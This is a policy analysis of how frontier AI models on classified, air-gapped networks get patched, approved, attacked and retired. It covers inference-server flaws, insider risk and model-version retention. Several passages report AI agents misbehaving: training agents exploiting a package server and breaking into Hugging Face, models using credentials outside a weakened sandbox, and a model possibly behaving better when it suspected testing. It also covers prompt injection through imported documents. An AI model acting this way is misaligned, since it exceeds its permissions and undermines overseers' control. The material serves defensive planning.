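Requiring approval can delay urgent fixes. Suppose a vendor discovers on a Friday that a flaw in its inference server lets one user read another's prompts. By evening it has patched its commercial service, and its cleared staff have the same patch ready for the classified network. If the contract treats the patch as material, they can't install it until an official approves it. That official must have the right clearance, be at work and understand the flaw well enough to decide. She may take an hour or wait for Tuesday's meeting. The rule adds less delay when the agency hosts the software itself, because the agency would have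 had to make the decision anyway.

Requiring more approvals can also make each review less careful. An official who receives several requests a week, nearly all of them harmless, will probably start signing them without much thought, as gateway reviewers tend to do when files arrive too often. The few requests that need close review, such as a new set of weights, then get as little scrutiny as a library update.

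A sensible compromise is to approve some kinds of change in advance. The requirement for "knowledge and approval" doesn't obviously mean a separate decision each time. An agency could let the operator install a signed security patch at once if the hashes of the weights and safeguards are unchanged and the model still passes a fixed set of test questions. The operator would have to report the patch within a day. New weights would always need an individual decision. The operator could install an urgent safeguard immediately if the agency can switch back to the old one by itself, since a filter that blocks too much may be as disruptive as the misuse it was meant to stop. The government would still control what the model does without holding up repairs. This depends on telling the three kinds of change apart reliably, which is easier if vendors stop bundling them.

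NSPM-11 restricts modifications, but in it Trump also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to revise their procurement so that national security staff don't lag behind the public. An official who reads only one of these instructions could reasonably approve every update or hardly any, depending on which one.

### When the cleared person can't judge the work

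Putting a trusted person between a vendor and a system adds little protection if that person can't understand what the vendor is doing. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers weren't allowed to access the systems directly, so they worked through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer would describe the job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and send the commands. The escort then copied them into the government's system.

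Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were low-paid former military personnel with little programming experience. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell. Officially, a cleared American made every change, but the clearance showed only that the escort was trustworthy and gave the department no information about the commands.

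Microsoft defended the programme at first, saying that it had other safeguards and that the government knew how it worked. Within days of the report, the company announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. Hegseth ordered a review. In August 2025 he announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, would require an outside audit of the programme at no cost to taxpayers, and would separately investigate whether the engineers had left anything harmful behind. The department then changed its rules for cloud vendors to bar personnel in China and require detailed records of maintenance by foreign staff.

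The reported work was on Impact Level 4 and 5 systems, which hold sensitive unclassified data, so the case doesn't show that foreign engineers sent commands to a Secret enclave. But the shortage behind it is probably worse on the high side, where fewer people have both the clearance and the expertise. Clearances can also take a long time, even for willing companies. Anthropic waited 18 months for the department to grant its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When an inference server fails inside an enclave and its only expert is uncleared, it is tempting to have her dictate commands to someone who is cleared. Barring engineers in one country removes the most alarming version of this, but the person typing still needs to be able to recognise a bad command. If nobody on site can, the operator could at least have a second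 engineer review the commands on the low side, then transfer them to the enclave as a signed script, which leaves a record of exactly what ran.

### When no supplier owns the question

In the escort case, too many people were involved in a single change. An operator of an air-gapped site described the opposite problem in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum. In May, NVIDIA had disclosed a flaw in its GPU drivers with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The operator, who looked after Dell servers at a financial company and had no NVIDIA support licence, asked Dell what to do, and Dell said to contact NVIDIA.

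In the post, the operator asked whether a closed network had to install the patch at all, which installed drivers already contained the fix, and which version to move the others to. Any change would have to go through an offline transfer and the site's change-control process, so a wrong guess about the version could waste a whole delivery. NVIDIA generally lets anyone download its data-centre drivers, but the operator had nobody whose duty was to say which one to install.

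The inventory in the post shows how driver versions can diverge at such a site. It appears to cover 11 servers with 55 GPUs, running five driver versions from three series. Two servers of the same model, with the same type and number of GPUs, had different drivers. A supplier responsible for the whole stack would probably have kept them on one tested version, as Google does by shipping its releases as a unit. Here the server maker sold the machines, the chipmaker wrote the driver, and the operator had to work out how they fitted together.

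This was a commercial site, and one forum post can't show how common the problem is. A government agency that buys a complete cloud service is unlikely to end up in this position, but one that hosts open weights on servers it bought separately could quite easily, especially if it let a support contract lapse or hired an integrator without deciding who would follow NVIDIA's bulletins. Before installation, such an agency should have a named contact for each layer who is obliged to say whether it is affected and what to install. It also needs a private way to ask, because the operator's post revealed the server models, GPUs and exact driver versions of a closed financial network on a public website.

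## What does a late patch expose on a disconnected network?

The operator of the closed financial network asked NVIDIA whether such a site had to install the driver patch at all. The question was sensible because offline patching is slow and can go wrong, and the owner of an enclave should know the risks of waiting.

The case for waiting to patch rests on three premises: outsiders can't reach the server because no connection leads to it, everyone who can reach it holds a clearance, and anyone who stole the model or its users' data would have no way to get them out. If all three were true, installing a patch six months late would do little harm. Whether they are true depends partly on the flaw, because flaws differ a lot in what an attacker needs to exploit them.

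### Six flaws and the access they require

The table lists recent flaws in the layers described earlier, newest first. The CVE numbers identify them in the public catalogue of software flaws.

| Software | Fix published | Severity | What the attacker needs first | Does an enclave remove this condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, an inference server (CVE-2026-15978) | None at disclosure on 30 July 2026 | No score given | A connection to a server without API keys | For outsiders only |
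| NVIDIA's GPU driver for Linux (CVE-2026-24187) | By 18 May 2026 | 8.8 out of 10 | An ordinary account on the GPU machine | For outsiders only |
| vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | By 2 February 2026 | Critical | The ability to send the server an image or video | For outsiders, unless a user imports the file for them |
| Triton (CVE-2025-23319 and two others) | 4 August 2025 | Critical | A direct connection to the server | For outsiders only |
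| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | 15 July 2025 | 9.0 | A way to get a malicious container started | No, because containers come in from outside |
| Messaging code shared by several inference servers | October 2024 to June 2025, with some never fully fixed | Up to 9.3 | A connection to the ports the servers use among themselves | For outsiders, and for most users if firewalls divide the internal network |

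SGLang is an open-source inference server. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notices about software flaws, described six in SGLang. If a server is set up without API keys, which are passwords for programs, the flaw in the table lets anyone who can reach the server copy all of the model's weights. Others let an attacker run code on the server or read its stored credentials. No patch existed and the maintainers hadn't responded, so CERT/CC advised users to restrict access to the server and turn off functions they didn't need. An enclave's administrators could do both on the same day without importing anything. But they might also have set up the server without keys because they relied on the network's isolation to keep outsiders away.

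Exploiting the driver flaw requires local access, so the attacker must already be able to run a program on the GPU machine. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), an ordinary account is enough, and the attacker may gain higher privileges, read or alter data, and run code. The record lists no known attacks as of late May. Raters disagree about how much the need for local access should count. NVIDIA gave this flaw 8.8 out of 10, and OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, rated the whole group of driver flaws high, but Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates all 15 flaws in the same bulletin low.

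The right rating for an enclave depends on what its users can do. An analyst who types questions into a web page has no local access, but a data scientist who runs her own code on the GPUs does. An intruder who has taken over the inference server probably has it too, because a container that uses the GPU communicates with the host's driver. Judging by the version numbers in the forum post, only three of the financial site's 11 servers had a driver new enough to include the fix.

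An attacker can use a malicious video to take over a vLLM server if the model it serves accepts video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates this flaw critical because the attack requires no login or action by a victim. A disconnected server can't fetch a malicious video from the internet, but analysts import footage as part of their work, and one of them could unknowingly give the file to the model.

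The vLLM fix was also slow to reach some packaged products. The US government's vulnerability database first recorded the flaw on 2 February (NVD, *CVE-2026-22778*), but Red Hat was still adding security notices for its own products on 29 June, 147 days later. Red Hat lists its Inference Server 3.3 as vulnerable until a build that dates from 25 June, if its number is read as a computer timestamp. An enclave that runs such a product may wait months for a fix to carry across the boundary.

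*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws the company found in Triton that together let someone without a login take over the server completely. NVIDIA published the fix 81 days after Wiz reported the flaws. In a chat service, requests normally pass through an application that forwards only the user's text and files, which would probably block this attack. Developers who build their own tools on a model often have a direct connection to the server, so they could carry out the attack.

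The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. A malicious container could use the 2025 flaw to escape its isolation and control the host machine and any other containers on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* advises administrators to ignore internet exposure when deciding how urgently to patch the flaw. The attacker only needs someone to start the malicious container. In an enclave, that could be a user who is allowed to run their own containers, or an administrator who imports an image from a compromised supplier.

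Many connected systems haven't installed that fix either. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 25 commercial GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026. The container flaw was still exploitable at several of them about a year after NVIDIA released its fix. The testers gained full control of the virtual machine around the container and did not try to go further. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, so an enclave that runs each user's containers inside a separate virtual machine can take longer to install this patch.

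The last row covers a mistake that programmers copied from one project to another. When a large model runs on several machines, their inference servers exchange messages. Oligo Security found that several servers accepted these messages as pickle files, the format that can run code when opened, without checking who had sent them. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta, vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular fixed their versions between October 2024 and June 2025. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none. The following July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same kind of mistake in another part of SGLang.

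Oligo Security found thousands of these message ports open to the public internet. Ports inside an enclave can't be reached from the internet, and a firewall between the GPU machines and the users' workstations would block most insiders too. The firewall is cheap and needs no patch, but it would not stop an intruder who already controls one of the GPU machines.

### Getting in without a connection

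Isolation stops the most common kind of attacker, who scans the internet for vulnerable machines. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers had used. His company, VulnCheck, runs vulnerable machines as bait, and attackers broke into some of them through the AI tool Langflow, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. None of these attackers could have reached an enclave.

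An attacker with no connection to the network can still exploit an unpatched server if an administrator imports a malicious model. In April 2026 CERT/CC described an SGLang flaw that lets a model's chat template run an attacker's code when someone uses the server to rank documents. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 9.8. CERT/CC had no patch to recommend, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as vulnerable. The risk is therefore greatest in an enclave that imports new models quickly but patches its server slowly.

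Documented attacks on isolated networks have mostly arrived on USB drives. In 2008 someone plugged an infected drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East. Deputy defense secretary William Lynn later wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on the drive and that it spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. The military spent more than a year removing it. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware designed to cross air gaps and found that all of them used USB drives.

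In 2024 ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had attacked a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. The group's malware waited on a connected computer until someone inserted a USB drive, then spread to an isolated computer through the drive and used the same drive to bring stolen files back. The people moving the drive didn't know what it carried. The same could happen to a courier who brings in patches, though read-only discs and a one-way procedure make it much harder.

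Prompt patching wouldn't have been enough to keep out Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's isolated Natanz plant, because it used four flaws that nobody had fixed. It also used one that Microsoft had fixed in 2008. These cases are good evidence that a determined government can get malware into an isolated network, but weaker evidence about inference software, since none of them involved an AI system.

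### Who is already inside

A clearance reduces the risk that someone will betray the government but does not eliminate it. Chelsea Manning, a cleared Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, many of them from SIPRNet, and carried them out on discs. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who helped maintain classified networks, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023.

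Neither of them needed a software flaw, because their accounts already let them read what they took. A flaw matters when an insider wants something her own account can't reach. The driver flaw, for example, may let a user who can run programs on one machine become its administrator, and she could then read the questions of everyone whose requests that machine handles. Patching keeps insiders from using such flaws to extend their access, but it doesn't stop them from misusing the access they already have.

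An attack can also come from an honest user's workstation. If an analyst opens an imported document that infects her workstation, the malware can send requests to the inference server in her name. The gateway's filters make this less likely, but they don't catch everything.

Another tenant could also exploit unpatched software. Agencies that share a classified cloud rely on the provider to keep them separate, and Nanos and colleagues found that commercial providers often fail at this. One provider ran software more than two years out of date, and the testers, with its permission, used the software's flaws to take control of a second account of their own. At another provider, a badly configured password on a monitoring system let them read usage records for every customer, including the national intelligence agency of a large economy. The records contained project names and counts of requests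 to vLLM.

No outsider can run the same tests on a classified region. The operators of Secret clouds are presumably more careful than these companies, many of which are young and growing fast, but the intelligence agency had evidently trusted one of the companies.

AI agents are a new source of insider risk. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search files, write code and run commands. If it reads an imported document that contains hidden instructions, it may follow them with the permissions of the analyst using it. A gateway can remove macros from a document, but the hidden instructions may be ordinary sentences, which the gateway is supposed to preserve.

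An agent can also look for flaws without any attacker telling it to. Nanos and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents, which were training without internet access, exploited the server that supplied their software packages and eventually broke into Hugging Face. An enclave with no route to the internet would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face but would not have protected the package server, and enclaves use the same kind of server to hold their updates. Where agents can run code, administrators should probably patch the local registry and package mirror as urgently as the inference server.

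### What an intruder can take or change

An intruder who controls the inference server can read the weights, because the server has to load them into memory to use them. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help once the model is running, unless the hardware also protects the memory from the server's administrator.

Getting the weights out of the enclave is much harder. An attacker could use the SGLang flaw to copy a terabyte of weights to another machine, but only within the enclave. An upward diode lets nothing out. Where a return path exists, a terabyte would be hard to get past the export review, and sending it would take four or five days at the speed of the German gateway that Hagemann and colleagues tested.

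A person with a portable drive could steal a model's weights from an enclave in less than an hour. Many secure sites search people, ban personal devices or disable USB ports for this reason, though the staff who carry updates need some exceptions. An attacker also has easier targets, because the weights of an open model are free to download and a closed model that also serves commercial customers runs in many connected data centres. Stealing weights from an enclave makes most sense when the version exists only there, such as one that an agency has trained on its own secrets.

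Other users' questions are more valuable and far smaller. A question can reveal which person or place an agency is interested in, and a few hundred questions fit in a file smaller than a photograph. An insider could memorise the important ones or write them down, and no gateway can prevent that.

An intruder might not have to take secrets out of the building to expose them. A Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read everything marked Secret. Agencies restrict many subjects to people who need to know about them, and keep the most sensitive in formal compartments with their own lists of approved readers. An inference server that works for several teams holds all their questions in memory at once. If an analyst on one team can read another team's questions, secrets have reached someone who shouldn't have them without leaving the enclave. Running a separate server for each compartment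 prevents this, but it uses more GPUs and gives administrators more servers to patch.

An attacker doesn't need a way out of the network to alter answers either. Someone who controls the server could change a name in a summary, leave out one report or insert a flaw into code that the model writes. The checks described in earlier sections would probably miss this because the change happens after the model has produced its answer. The hashes of the weights would still match the developer's manifest, and the model would have passed its evaluation. Stuxnet did something similar at Natanz when it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

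The damage could spread if agents act on the model's answers. Nanos and colleagues warn that someone who controls a commercial inference provider could send commands to customers' coding agents, and that an agent running without human approval would carry them out. In an enclave, an intruder could use the same method to move from the inference server to its users' workstations.

There seems to be no public case of an attacker stealing a model's weights, altering its answers or moving data between compartments through it on a classified network. Altered answers and leaks between compartments seem more likely than stolen weights, because the network boundary only obstructs taking data out. It largely prevents the removal of a terabyte of weights but may not stop a page of text, and it doesn't prevent sabotage, which requires no data to leave.

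### What auditors have found

Public audits of patching on classified networks are rare and usually heavily redacted.

In December 2018 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of how military sites protected technical information about missile defence on classified networks. The auditors visited five of 104 sites. At three of them, administrators had not consistently fixed known flaws, and one flaw public since 1990 was still unfixed in 2018. The auditors also found unlocked server racks and poor control of removable media. The audit shows that classified networks can stay unpatched for many years, but it can't show how common these problems were because it covered only five sites, which the auditors chose themselves.

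Two months earlier the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had published a review of weapon systems, many of which have no internet connection. In one case a two-person test team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. In another, testers found that developers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from the previous test. Some officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic.

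Both audits are eight years old and predate the use of frontier models on classified networks. A large cloud provider's Secret region, with full-time staff and a commercial counterpart, is probably in much better condition than a missile-defence site was in 2018. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may be closer to what the audits found.

### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

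A published patch also reveals where the flaw is, since attackers can compare the old code with the new. The time they need to develop a working attack from that comparison is therefore a rough guide to how long an enclave can wait to install the patch.

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was minus 7 days in 2025. The average is negative because many attackers use flaws before a patch exists, and no patching schedule can prevent those attacks.

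Garrity used a different measure and found a longer interval. Among the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 23 percent of them on or before the day of publication. Most flaws are never listed; the list grew by 1.4 entries for every 100 new flaws published.

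Eighty days is a short time for an enclave to install a patch. One of Google's air-gapped releases seems to have contained a Linux image that was already 71 days old, which would leave nine days for transfer, testing and installation. The comparison is rough because both sets of figures mostly describe internet-facing products, such as website software and network equipment. Attackers have less reason to rush to exploit a GPU driver that they can rarely reach.

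AI is making attacks quicker to write. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model recent security patches and asked it to build working attacks on the flaws they fixed. The model succeeded with 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 attacks from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, and each gave an ordinary user full control. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest complete attack about 5.7 hours. All eight were ready within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, whereas Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's devices.

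Anthropic was testing its own product, but independent reviewers broadly agree with it about this skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit flaws rather than find them. Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on searching for them. It concluded that wide access to such models would require much faster patching. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

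These skills are spreading beyond the companies that restrict them. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is making attacks faster and more sophisticated (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Nanos and colleagues wrote some of their test attacks with help from open-weight models, which anyone can run privately.

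The effect is harder to see in records of real attacks. Kutscher attributes most successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures. Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI, about the same share as for other flaws, and he considers the danger overhyped so far. But he grouped flaws by how they were discovered, and attackers can just as easily use AI to exploit a flaw that a human found. His count also ends in June 2026, soon after the strongest models appeared.

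Writing attacks faster solves only one of the problems an attacker faces against an enclave. Anthropic notes that in a real campaign the attacker also has to find the target, deliver the attack and avoid detection, and isolation makes all of these harder. An outsider who has a working attack within a day may still need months to get it onto a USB drive that someone carries inside.

The change matters more for insiders, who have the access but usually lack the skill. A disgruntled analyst could not have written an attack on a GPU driver a few years ago, but a capable model might now write most of it for her. She may not have to smuggle the attack in, because the enclave has its own frontier model that could help her write it there. Anthropic found that, with their safeguards turned off, its public models could also build attacks. The monitor on Claude Gov could score a suspicious request but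 not block it, though the model might still refuse because of its training. An enclave that is slow to patch should at least have somebody read those scores.

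## What do old model versions cost when they accumulate?

Installing a new model leaves the old weights in the file store until somebody deletes them, and often some users keep sending requests to the old model. A stale version is one that an enclave still stores or serves after the developer has replaced it. Nobody publishes a list of the versions on a classified network, so the counts below are worked examples, and the retirement dates come from government clouds that hold unclassified data.

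### Why agencies keep them

The best reason to keep an old version is that people have already checked their work on it. Suppose an agency uses a model to extract ship names and positions from reports into a database, and its staff have spent weeks adjusting the instructions and comparing the results with their own reading. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a software blog, warns that a newer version can change its format, tone or handling of odd cases without raising an error. A person could still understand a date written in a different format, but the database might silently store it wrong.

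Some agencies also need to reproduce old results. If a summary contributed to a bad decision, investigators may want to run the same question again, which requires the original weights, inference server and settings. A log of questions and answers meets much of this need and is far cheaper to keep. But it can't show how the model would have answered a slightly different question, which investigators would want to know when looking into a systematic error.

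An old version is also a fallback if the new one has a fault that the tests missed. The operator of a connected service can download the previous version again, but an enclave's operator would have to bring a terabyte back across the boundary, so a local copy is more useful there. Developers also keep older models in service. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead.

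Replacing a model version requires testers with clearances, who are scarce. If an agency has ten workflows and can retest two a month, moving them all to the new version takes five months, and the agency has to run both versions in the meantime. By then the developer may have released another. If a new version arrives every three months and each stays in use for a year, the enclave always has four in service.

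Keeping the previous version for a while is justified because a fallback is needed and testers are scarce, but these are poor reasons to keep the version from three releases ago. Keeping a version that old is justified only if a specific workflow or investigation requires it and a named person still wants it.

### Counting the copies

Suppose a department buys models from three vendors and keeps four versions from each. It runs them in three enclaves, and each enclave stores two copies of every version, one for use and one as a backup. The department then has 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 sets of weights to protect, compared with 18 if it kept only one version from each vendor.

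Each set needs an access list, an inventory entry, a signed manifest and, if the operator encrypts it, a key. Checking all the hashes takes about 17 minutes a set, or about 20 hours for 72 sets and 5 hours for 18. Disk space is a minor burden, since 72 sets at a terabyte each fit on a few shelves of ordinary storage.

The real number of copies is probably higher, because GPU servers may cache the weights they have served, and couriers' drives and low-side staging machines may hold more. An inventory of only the main file store would miss these copies, which are also the most likely to remain when someone decides to delete a version.

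Still, comparing 72 copies with 18 exaggerates the danger to the newest models. The department has 18 copies of its current versions under either policy, and the other 54 don't help a thief who wants a current version. The old copies increase the risk of theft only if someone would want one.

### When an old version is worth stealing

Most old model versions don't stay worth stealing for long. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, and once they have caught up with a particular closed model, there is little reason to steal it for its general abilities. Some of the models that governments keep were never worth stealing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced that four models could handle controlled military data. Two were sizes of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone could already download. The other two,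 Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2024, and open-weight models have long since overtaken them.

The clearest exception is a version that an agency has trained on its own secrets, because it stays valuable as long as the secrets do. A model with an unusual skill, such as writing attacks on software, may also stay valuable until an open-weight model matches it at that task.

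An old version can also help someone attack the current one. An attacker with the old weights on a private machine can try thousands of hidden instructions unnoticed, then use the successful ones on the current version. Attacks do carry over between models. The security company Gray Swan built a test from 1,804 attacks that it chose because they worked on many models. An old version is probably a better practice target than an unrelated open-weight model, because it likely shares training data and methods with the current version. I know of no public measurement of how much better it is.

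An attacker may still have reason to tamper with an old model that is otherwise worthless, because a fallback sits unchecked for months until the new version fails and an administrator starts the old one in a hurry. Checking its hashes again before starting it takes minutes and would catch the tampering.

### Older versions can behave worse

If an old version is still in use, its behaviour matters more than its resale value. Anthropic publishes the most useful comparisons because it runs many of the same tests on successive models. The figures below describe its commercial models and don't show which versions any enclave runs.

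In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent, Pogorelec reports. Isolating an enclave does not prevent this, because the credentials an agent might pick up are inside the enclave too. Part of the improvement may not be real, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

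Newer versions have also become better at resisting prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results from Gray Swan's test, which covers 37 scenarios that include writing code, using tools and operating a computer:

| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
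| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The second column of results matters more to an agency that imports documents in bulk, because an attacker can plant fifteen documents as easily as one. By that measure, staying on Fable 5 would mean accepting more than six times the risk. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan keeps adding new attacks, so old scores also go out of date.

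The gap between some earlier versions was much wider. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report, gives approximate results, taken from a chart, for a different Gray Swan test with 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded about 18 percent of the time against Opus 4.6 and 14 percent against Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.1 percent against Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, more capable class of model, so age doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which is in the same product line.

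A newer model can be safer than an older one in some respects and less safe in others. Mythos 5.1 refused 86 percent of malicious computer-use tasks, while the older Opus 5 refused 94 percent. Mythos 5.1 did better on malicious coding requests, refusing 90 percent compared with 84 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models and somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept a user's claim to have authorization. Prompt injections succeeded about as rarely when Fable 5.1's safeguards passed a request to the older Opus 4.8 as when Fable 5.1 handled the request.

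Changing developers can affect safety more than changing versions. Among the other developers' models in the Gray Swan test, the best gave way within 15 attempts in 9.2 percent of cases, and most did in 24 to 53 percent. Although Gray Swan ran the test, Anthropic chose to publish it, and the other developers' models may have had different safeguards switched on. An agency should therefore run its own comparison before it retires a version on safety grounds, testing for the behaviours that would do the most harm in its own work.

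### The dependency trap

An old model can also keep old software in service. An inference server needs code for every model design and compression format it supports, and its maintainers may eventually drop support for those that few people use. For example, an agency might run a compressed model from 2025 on a vLLM release from that year. It would need a 2026 release to fix the flaw that lets a malicious video take over the server. If that release can't read the model's compression format, the agency has to either leave the flaw unpatched or stop using the model.

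New server software can often run the old model, but it can change some of the model's answers. An agency that kept the model because it had validated those answers then has to validate them again. The easiest way to avoid that is not to patch the server, and the old software then stays in use as long as the model does. There seem to be no public figures on how often government systems go unpatched for this reason.

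Keeping an old model usually blocks patches only inside the server's container, so administrators can normally still patch the driver and operating system underneath. If the server is open source, an engineer can sometimes copy a fix into the old code, but the agency then has to maintain a private version. Otherwise, the agency can limit what an attacker could reach by running the old server in its own virtual machine, accepting only text, and admitting only the users who need it. These measures are reasonable for a few months, but after a year or two, retesting the workflow on a newer model is probably less work.

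Keeping several old model versions adds to the patching work because they may need different server releases. If four model versions depend on three server releases, staff have to check every new advisory against all three and may have to find three separate fixes.

Nobody can attack a fallback while its server is switched off. The danger comes in an emergency, when the administrator starts last year's model on last year's server. She can avoid this by briefly running the fallback model on the current server after each patch, so that she can fix any problems before she needs it.

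In a managed service, the provider deals with all of this. Microsoft promises that a model's weights and programming interface won't change while the model is generally available in Azure Government, its cloud for American public agencies. It also promises that security patches to the surrounding software won't affect the model's outputs, which presumably means that users won't notice a difference, because identical outputs would be hard to guarantee. Microsoft has to keep these promises for every version it offers, which gives it a good reason to retire old ones.

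### Retirement dates in commercial and government clouds

Microsoft's policy for Azure Government is to close a model to new customers 12 months after its commercial launch and retire it at 18 months, after which every request fails. The replacement arrives in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the retirement and in the government cloud about 30 days before. Microsoft switches many customers to the new version automatically where a matching one is available, but customers with reserved capacity must switch themselves.

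Amazon's Bedrock service has a similar system. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on the service and six months' notice before the end date, with higher prices likely in the last three months. For later models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice at either six months or 45 days. Customers can sometimes keep a model past its end date, but only by private arrangement with the developer.

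The table compares dates from both companies' schedules. Microsoft published its commercial dates by June 2026 and its government dates by May, so some may have changed since.

| Model | Cloud service | Commercial end date | Government end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Azure | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock | 10 September 2026 in US regions | 10 September 2026 |
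| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Azure | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Azure | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bedrock | 8 April 2027 | None announced |
| GPT-5.1 | Azure | 15 May 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

Most of the dates match. The main exception is GPT-4.1, which stays in the government cloud for an extra year. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but its policy allows an extension when a replacement reaches the government cloud late. Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o in the commercial cloud, but GPT-4.1 in the government cloud. A government customer who followed that advice on 1 October moved to a model that was due to leave the commercial cloud 13 days later.

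Matching end dates also give government users less time with a model, because they usually get it later. Claude 3 Haiku was already more than 14 months old when AWS announced its approval for controlled military data in May 2025, and it had less than 16 months left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose identifier carries a February 2025 date, reached Amazon's GovCloud that July, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025). An earlier edition of Amazon's *Model lifecycle* schedule set its end there for 30 July 2026, about a year later. The delay was shorter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about six weeks, judging by its identifier and the date of AWS's announcement (2025). In April 2026 Microsoft still labelled GPT-5.1 as new in Azure Government, five months after its commercial release.

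Testing a model costs more per month of service when the model is used only briefly, so agencies have a reason to want models retained longer. They also can't always rely on the cloud for a fallback. On Bedrock, a customer may lose access to a model in its notice period after 15 days without using it, so a fallback that sits unused could become unavailable before it is needed.

Neither company seems to publish a retirement schedule for its Secret or Top Secret regions. The partner sets the dates on partner-run services such as Bedrock, as Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* explains, and they can differ from the developer's. A forced retirement on a classified network would also be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's ban on shutdowns by suppliers, so the government probably makes the final decision there. Open-weight models on an agency's own machines have no retirement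 date unless the agency sets one. The simplest solution is to put an expiry date in each version's approval and require a written reason to extend it.

### How long the removal of Anthropic's models took

The removal of Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's classified systems is a rare measure of how long a withdrawal takes. On 5 March 2026 the department told its staff to remove them within 180 days, by 1 September. Vincent reports that on 10 September, day 189, Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the work had moved and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The withdrawal was therefore taking slightly longer than the six months' notice that Amazon usually gives its customers.

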